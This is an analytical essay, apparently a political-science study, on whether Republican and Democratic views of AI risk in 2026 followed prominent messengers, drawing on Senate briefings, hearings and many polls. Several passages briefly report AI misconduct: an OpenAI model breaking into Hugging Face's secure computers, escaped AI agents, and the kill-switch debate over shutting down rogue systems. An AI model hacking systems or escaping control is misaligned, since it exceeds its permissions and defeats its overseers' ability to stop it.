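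Cruz's suspicion did not stop him from negotiating. WLRN links him, Senate Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar to a revived AI safety bill. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks. A senator's corridor remarks about a company's motives may therefore be a poor guide to whether he will work with it.

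### Hinton's politics

Hinton has no company to protect, so these accusations hardly apply to him. He has made far more political statements on the record than Altman. After he left Google, he received a request to talk every two minutes, according to Fortune (2023), but his socialism attracted little attention.

Hinton became more openly partisan as the Trump administration cut science funding. In March 2025 he wrote on X that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, should expel Musk because of the damage he was doing to American scientific institutions. Musk, who was then leading DOGE, called the comments "carelessly ignorant, cruel and false". People who followed the exchange saw a political fight between two men who had recently given the same estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton later accused Trump of undermining American science too.

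On November 18, 2025, Bernie Sanders interviewed Hinton at Georgetown University in Washington. Both men argued that AI could hurt working-class people in particular by replacing their jobs, according to The Hoya, the university's student newspaper. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) also put jobs and the lack of regulation first. Hinton's argument about intelligence and control has no obvious political side, but a Republican who heard it alongside Sanders' argument about economic inequality could see it as part of a left-wing program.

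The conservative site HotAir mocked Sanders but took Hinton seriously, and The Blaze's column did not mention Hinton's politics. These conservative writers seem to have given Hinton's expertise more weight than his association with Sanders.

RedState, another conservative site, is less generous. Its *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) describes the whole alarm as a campaign by Democrats and the media, though it does not attack Hinton. It quotes Thune's complaint that Democrats "clearly are trying to politicize this". Mike Johnson similarly pointed out that the election was 49 days away. A scientist who appears with Sanders can become part of that story without saying anything about the election. Altman faces the nonpartisan charge that he wants money, while Hinton is more exposed to the partisan charge that he is helping Democrats win votes.

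### The briefing of September 16

Sanders invited Hinton to Washington again for a private Senate briefing on September 16, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Sanders planned an hour for senators of both parties. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, also reported in advance that the briefing would be bipartisan.

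Hinton told lawmakers that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC News, says he called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

Sanders said after the briefing that members of Congress felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Kennedy was the only Republican senator who attended, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites NBC. According to a software-written summary on the same page, Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected to Hinton's proposal for shutdown mechanisms in AI systems. If Paul objected at the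 briefing, the two accounts conflict.

Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on the Senate floor that night to pass a bill requiring AI companies to keep a way to shut down a rogue system. Paul blocked it, and told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day. The two reports are compatible because Paul was objecting to Kennedy's bill, in a different room from the briefing. The summary seems to have treated the briefing and the floor debate as one event.

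It probably did the same with the proposal. Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He could still support one as a stopgap, but he was asking for a slowdown, which Kennedy's bill would not cause. Kennedy said the bill "doesn't affect innovation" and would not put the government in charge.

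Kennedy had worried about AI for years before he attended Hinton's briefing. At the 2023 hearing, before asking Altman for his proposals, he told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill people. He pushed a safety bill on the day of Hinton's briefing, but RedState reports that he was already talking about the bill on Tuesday, a day earlier, so Hinton probably did not persuade him to support it. Kennedy is the only Republican known to have both questioned Altman and gone to hear Hinton, which suggests that his interest in the subject brought him to both.

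### Host, motive or message

The more senators came, the more strongly the lack of Republicans suggests that party affected attendance. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If party did not affect attendance, the guests would be like a random draw from the 99 senators other than Sanders.

| Senators who came, besides Sanders | Chance that at most one would be a Republican |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
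| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

One Republican among three guests would be unremarkable, but if there were ten guests, party almost certainly affected who came. Even then, the count would not show whether Republicans were avoiding Sanders, Hinton or the subject.

Disagreement with the message doesn't explain the absences very well. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW they took the risks from AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is about 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but reporters cannot have heard from all of them, so the true share is probably higher. Kennedy was about 2% of Republican senators.

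House Republicans had also worked with Democrats on AI bills. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a kill switch bill with Ted Lieu, and Mike Lawler of New York worked with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, on a bill to track AI agents. Jay Obernolte of California went furthest. His bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A Republican willing to back that bill is unlikely to avoid a briefing because the subject is too alarming.

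Suspicion of commercial motives explains the Republican absences even less well. The Republicans quoted by Raw Story were talking about companies with products to sell, and none of the briefing's three speakers runs an AI company. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) likewise describes doubts about industry leaders. If such suspicion were the main obstacle, Hinton should have drawn more Republicans than Altman would have.

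The remaining explanation is the host and his goals. Two weeks before the briefing, Sanders had announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence". A week after the briefing, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the legislation, which would also create a federal agency, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A Republican who wanted testing requirements could reasonably worry that attending would look like support for the ban. The election was seven weeks away, and AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that prominent Democratic candidates were already pressing for sweeping action.

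A subcommittee hearing two weeks later, on September 30, gives a rough comparison because a Republican, Hawley, chaired it. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the session, which was called "Rogue AI". The main expert was Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two Democrats, Blumenthal and Andy Kim of New Jersey, took an active part and called for more than voluntary measures.

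| Event | Host | Main speaker | Format | Members' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Blumenthal, Democrat | Altman | Public hearing | Supporters and doubters of an agency in both parties |
| May 2025 | Cruz, Republican | Altman | Public hearing | Focus on competition and infrastructure |
| September 16, 2026 | Sanders, independent allied with Democrats | Hinton | Private briefing | One Republican senator came |
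| September 30, 2026 | Hawley, Republican | Painter | Public hearing | Democrats took part and wanted stronger rules |

The difference in format could by itself explain the difference in attendance, so it may not mean that Democrats are more willing than Republicans to attend the other party's events. Senators sit on a subcommittee whoever chairs it, and hearings offer cameras and a transcript. Sanders' briefing was optional, and people outside the room would not see who asked a good question. Hawley is also an unusual Republican on this subject, and had opened an investigation into OpenAI earlier that month.

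The senators who appear in more than one of these events behaved much the same whoever was speaking. Hawley asked Altman in 2023 why people shouldn't be able to sue AI companies, and was still arguing for liability at his own hearing in 2026. Cruz opposed approval requirements in 2025, when Altman agreed with him, and distrusted the companies' calls for regulation in 2026, when Altman disagreed with him. Blumenthal wanted enforceable rules throughout. This fits Zaller's claim that people with many stored considerations are hard to persuade, and it suggests that among senators the messenger mostly affects whose invitations are accepted.

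### Why four events cannot settle it

Hinton's two political appearances in Washington were both with Sanders, and Altman's hearings were never with him. No comparison between the two men can therefore separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the host. The same is true of motive, because Altman always has a company and Hinton never does. Suppose Republicans responded to Altman more warmly than to Hinton by some amount. The sum would be:

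difference observed = effect of the speaker + effect of the host + effect of the format + effect of the message

The four events together provide only one rough observation, which is too little to estimate four unknown quantities. An event with Hinton as Hawley's witness would help most, because it would have the same speaker with a different host. A private briefing with Altman, hosted by Sanders, would be almost as useful, though Sanders seems unlikely to invite him.

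Staff in a friendly office could also run a small experiment, sending half of the Republican senators an invitation from Sanders alone and the other half the same invitation signed by Sanders and Kennedy. If 2% accepted the first invitation, roughly the rate in September, about 28% would have to accept the joint one for the difference to reach 2.8 standard errors, the threshold used earlier for 80% power. That is seven or eight Republicans out of 26 or 27. Gaining three or four extra senators through a joint signature would matter a great deal to a bill's chances, but the Senate is too small for an experiment to detect that effect reliably.

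## Whether party opinion on AI followed the speakers

The Senate is too small for an experiment, but pollsters ask thousands of voters about AI every month. If voters take their views of AI from prominent people, the gap between Republican and Democratic opinion on AI should change when one of those people changes political sides or a party leader speaks out about AI. Musk changed sides between 2022 and 2024, and in September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI two days after Musk endorsed one.

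### Concern before 2026

On Pew's question about whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, Republicans used to be the more concerned party, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited, against 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

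During those two years Musk became the Republicans' best-known ally to have warned about AI, yet Republicans became less concerned. He doesn't seem to have persuaded his new party to share his worries. The decline is more consistent with Trump's influence, since he returned to office in January 2025 as a promoter of the industry. People may also have grown used to ChatGPT, but that should have reassured Democrats too, and their concern rose at each of these readings, from 31% in 2021.

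A later survey comes closer to isolating the effect of who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Biden was president, with answers from February 2026. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
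|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful about the government than Democrats under Biden and 13 points less doubtful under Trump, a swing of 29 points. Zaller found the same pattern in opinions of the budget deficit. Trump had rolled back AI rules, so Republicans had gained confidence in a government that was regulating less. Some of them may think light rules work best, but a simpler explanation is that they trusted Trump.

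The parties also split over the companies, though less sharply. This change was not visible in the national total, which was the same in both years, with 59% of adults lacking confidence in the companies.

These answers show that partisans judge the people overseeing AI by party, but not that anyone changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

### Different questions, different gaps

The table lists the closest available poll questions, because no pollster has asked Republicans and Democrats the same question about extinction every few months since 2023. The wording changes in almost every row.

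| Interviews | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% | About 75% | 0 |
| June 2024 | A careful approach is better than moving as fast as possible | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
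| February 27–March 3, 2026 | Negative feelings about AI | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| September 15–16, 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported the 2023 and 2024 polls, which were conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants AI companies to move more cautiously. Pew's question is described above. The two rows on government regulation come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Newsmax reported the NBC News poll on feelings about AI. The September figures are from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007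 likely voters, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The October figures are from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Much of the apparent growth in the gap between the parties, from the top of the table to the bottom, comes from differences in the poll questions. When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed, the parties nearly agree, even in September 2026. They differ by more than 20 points when asked about their feelings, the government's performance or whether the risks are "very" serious.

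The questions about extinction are especially hard to compare. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% would agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity but might not call the risk "high".

Even polls from the same week differ on how partisan views of AI are. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18 and concludes that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". In the *Economist*'s YouGov poll, which began on September 18, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the risks were very serious. Both could be right if Republicans and Democrats have the same worries but Democrats feel them more strongly.

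Annenberg's two waves are the clearest measure of change because the wording stayed the same and 93% of the people interviewed in the spring answered again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. Nationally it rose by 2.5 points, with a margin of error from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise. The party gap was already wide in the spring and changed little.

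### The pace of AI

Several polls in 2026 asked whether AI was moving too fast, and their results show how much a small change in a question can matter. On May 9–11, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought so (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026), which looks like a drop among Democrats.

But the national answers in the first poll add up to 100%, while 12% of people in the later one chose none of the three answers ("too quickly", "about right" or "too slowly"), apparently because they could say they weren't sure. Without them, 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said "too quickly", almost exactly the earlier figures. The table makes the same correction for YouGov's July poll, assuming that equal shares of both parties were unsure. It also includes the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too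 fast, poll finds* (2026), in which almost nobody was unsure.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats, as published | Republicans, as published | Democrats with an opinion | Republicans with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 68% | 56% | 76% | 63% |
| AP-NORC, September | About three quarters | About half | About three quarters | About half |

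In the published figures, Democrats became less worried over the summer and then more worried in September. In the corrected figures, Democrats hardly moved, and the gap between the parties grew because Republicans became less worried.

Some of the Republican decline came before Trump's post about guardrails. If YouGov interviewed about 500 Republicans each time, the standard error of the 10-point drop between June and July is about 3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The further drop by September is measured by comparing YouGov's July poll with a poll by AP-NORC, which found more people who thought AI was moving too slowly (8%, against 2% in the YouGov poll), so part of that drop may reflect who answered and how AP-NORC asked.

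### What the leaders said in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed, The Straits Times reported. Trump posted about guardrails on September 14.

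| Speaker | Side | Signal in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Republican | The US is in a contest it can't afford to lose, and his leadership is the only guardrail needed |
| Mike Johnson | Republican | Don't panic or legislate in an emergency session, but sit down with AI executives |
| Anna Paulina Luna | Republican | Hold a special session on AI |
| Josh Hawley | Republican | Investigate OpenAI and make companies liable for harm |
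| Musk | Republican donor | Agrees with Amodei that companies should slow down |
| Chuck Schumer | Democrat | "Warning bells are ringing", and all senators need a classified briefing |
| Hakeem Jeffries, House Democratic leader | Democrat | Congress must "act urgently" |
| Bernie Sanders | Allied with Democrats | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced systems |

Democratic voters heard different remedies, but nobody prominent told them not to worry, while Republican voters heard their own side disagree in public. The Republican split was already visible in 2025. Tech Brew (2025) described a populist wing at odds with the party's Silicon Valley allies, and 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws that summer.

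That disagreement makes September a useful test. Republicans who followed Musk should have become more worried about AI, and those who followed Trump less worried.

### How Republicans responded

Interviews for *Trump and AI* started the day after Trump's post. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42% weren't sure.

Republicans also did not share the priority they most often attributed to Trump. Among Republicans in the poll, 73% put safety ahead of innovation, while 28% thought that Trump did. So at least 45% (73 minus 28) put safety first without believing that he did. Some of them may not have known his position, since 30% of Republicans couldn't say what he prioritized. But 42% thought he put innovation first, so at least 15% (73 plus 42, minus 100) put safety first while believing that he put innovation first.

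Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is evidence to the contrary. Navigator, a progressive polling project, interviewed people on October 1–5, just after Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and argued that the companies should regulate themselves. Republicans' net favorability toward AI rose from −1 in September to +15, while the national figure rose by 10 points. If 45% of the people interviewed were Republicans, their change accounts for about 7 of those 10 points.

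The October shift among Republicans may not be due to Trump, because they had already stood at +17 in December 2025. Perhaps the warnings and the news about escaped AI agents worried them in September, and Trump reassured them. Or the September sample happened to include unusually gloomy Republicans and the October sample was normal. Navigator also singled out Republicans and older men from a larger set of groups because their views had moved, and the largest shifts in any poll are partly due to chance. Most Americans (59%) had heard little or nothing about the news from the White House, which makes it harder to attribute such a large change within days to that news.

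### Trump, the companies, the incidents or the rules

Four explanations compete for the party gap, and the polls treat them very differently.

Trump's signals best explain the turnaround in trust between 2024 and 2026, but they explain less of what Republicans want done about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, though Republicans were more likely to say that competing with China was highly important. Trump and Johnson make the same argument about China, but Republicans may have been more worried about China than Democrats were before either man applied that concern to AI.

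A general dislike of technology companies can't explain much of the gap because both parties share it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, in which 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to give safety enough priority. Pew's figures suggest that Trump is also part of the explanation, because the parties had the same confidence in AI companies in 2024 and diverged after he began backing the industry.

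AI incidents should frighten both parties, and in one sense they have. In the October ABC poll, majorities of Republicans and Democrats saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, as an OpenAI model had already done at Hugging Face. The parties differed by 16 points on the risk of human extinction from AI, which has no precedent. But incidents don't explain changes in the partisan gap well. Between early June and late July, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, Republicans became less likely to say that AI was moving too quickly. Engagious found in August that most people in its focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in.

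Between the two Annenberg waves, about four months apart, opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republican opposition grew even though Trump's administration was promoting AI throughout that period, which shows that a concrete problem people might see from their own street can move them away from their president's position.

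The remaining possible explanation is long-standing views of regulation. Republicans usually want less of it, which could produce the 22-point gap on whether the government has done too little even if the speakers had no influence. But confidence in regulators isn't fixed. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found in June 2026 that most Democrats doubted the government's AI policy while Republicans were divided. Two years earlier, Republicans had been the more doubtful party. More than half of Republicans also told Annenberg that a government led by their own party had regulated AI too little.

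The gap between the parties widens again when survey questions name the leaders. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump, and 73% of Democrats said better while 68% of Republicans said worse. In each party, 22% expected no difference on AI, compared with 7% or less on immigration. AP-NORC found that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

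### Did Democratic leaders lead?

The evidence is clearer for Democrats, and it doesn't suggest that they followed their leaders. Democratic concern had been rising since 2021, but Jeffries was still avoiding a position on state AI rules in December 2025. In the Demand Progress poll that week, 56% of Democrats wanted him and Schumer to fight Republican attempts to block those rules. Schumer's warning came nine months later. This fits Zaller's later view that politicians often choose positions by guessing what voters will want.

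Democrats may instead have reacted against Trump, but I would guess that much of the increase in their worry about AI had nothing to do with party. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* shows that the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025. It rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, who have no party leader to follow. It must therefore have risen much less among Republicans, and theirs is probably the trend that needs a partisan explanation.

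### How an issue becomes partisan

Speakers are only one of the things that can make AI a partisan issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why the first American AI laws passed with support from both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined debates over laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

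The researchers identify four triggers of partisanship. Legislators may define the problem in competing ways, for example as discrimination or as competition with other countries. They may disagree over the tools, such as a study group or a ban. The people who campaign on the issue may look partisan. The issue may also fall within a field, such as criminal justice, where the parties already have fixed positions. Early advocates avoided these triggers by linking AI to less divisive fields, a strategy the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

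The third trigger concerns the speakers. Jacobson and her colleagues argue that credible academics help keep support from both parties, while technology executives and civil rights groups can set the parties against each other. On that view, Hinton would help a bipartisan campaign more than Musk or Altman would, as long as he still looks like an academic, an image his appearances with Sanders put at risk.

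The second trigger may matter more for the autumn of 2026. The researchers found that early agreement weakened when legislators moved from soft measures to stronger ones, and Congress had moved from expressing concern to debating bans and shutdown powers. That shift could open a gap between the parties even if no famous person commented on it.

The study is a limited guide to voters' views. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part. The case studies covered only laws that passed and left out bills that failed because of party conflict, which would make early AI policy look less divided than it was.

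### A politician without a party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician takes a side on AI. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. One group read nothing, and the others read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation.

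| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No reliable change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |

In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The statements changed opinions roughly as expected but did not make participants more willing to act. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which may have tired some of them. But the pessimistic group had to do the same and was no less willing to sign the petitions, so fatigue is probably not the full explanation.

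The statements mostly weakened people's earlier views. The pessimistic one mainly affected optimists, and the optimistic one mainly affected pessimists. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why parties had not taken positions on AI, since politicians gain little from an issue on which arguments make people's views more moderate. By September 2026 the leaders of both parties had taken positions anyway.

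Reactions did not differ by political ideology, which suggests that conservatives and liberals respond alike to arguments about AI when no party is attached. This makes it more likely that the 2026 gap comes from something people have come to associate with AI since the experiment. However, the statements were about jobs and wages, and a warning about extinction might divide people for other reasons. Because the politician had no name or party, the experiment could measure the effect of the message but not of the messenger.

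The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. Trump had won the American election in the meantime and the German government had collapsed, so other news may have drawn attention away from the statements. The effect of a single speech about AI, by Trump or Amodei, could fade just as quickly unless others keep repeating its message.

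### Warnings that few people looked up

Authority figures have warned about AI since 2023, but the public showed little interest in regulation in response. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tracks online searches through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

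These figures cover the whole public, but a rise among one party's voters can't be hiding a large fall among the other's, because searches started near zero. The warnings seem to have led few people in either party to search for more information.

Searching is a demanding test of influence, though, because a voter can believe Hinton and never search for "AI regulation". The researchers also work for organizations that want campaigners to talk about nearer harms. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supports that advice, with jobs and children doing best and extinction worst in every demographic group. If a warning raises little interest, the speaker's party can have little effect on how people respond to it.

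### A president against a donor and a scientist

Musk and Trump gave Republicans opposite advice within two days, and the polls that followed fit Trump's advice better. Republicans were less likely than in the spring to say that AI was moving too fast, and by early October they viewed it more favorably than in September. I think a president's cue probably outweighs a donor's, because almost everyone knows who the president is and what party he leads, and reporters repeat what he says about AI for days.

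About three weeks after Amodei's essay, 83% of Americans told Navigator that they were not familiar with him, and 65% said the same of Altman. Most people who heard about the call for a slowdown must have attributed it to "AI leaders" without knowing who wrote the essay. Musk is famous enough to have made the essay sound Republican, but he then stood beside Trump at the White House on September 29. A Republican who trusted both men could conclude that Musk was satisfied.

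There is no polling trend for Hinton, and his September briefing reached senators rather than voters. Any influence he has through the journalists and legislators who repeat him might not show up in national polls.

Poll trends can't separate the effect of Musk's endorsement from that of Trump's post, because the two came too close together for any pollster to interview people between them. If the endorsement raised Republican worry by 3 points and the post lowered it by 8, polls would show a 5-point fall. They would show the same fall if the endorsement had no effect and the post lowered worry by 5, or if neither had an effect and Republicans had tired of the subject.

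Comparing groups of Republicans would be a better test of whether Trump's cue caused the decline than another national average. If it did, the decline should be concentrated among the 77% of Republicans who approve of him and among people who had heard about his post. If Republicans had just got used to AI, the other 23% should have become less worried too. Annenberg is well placed to check, because it interviewed its panel in June and July, before any of the September speeches, and could ask the same people the same questions again.
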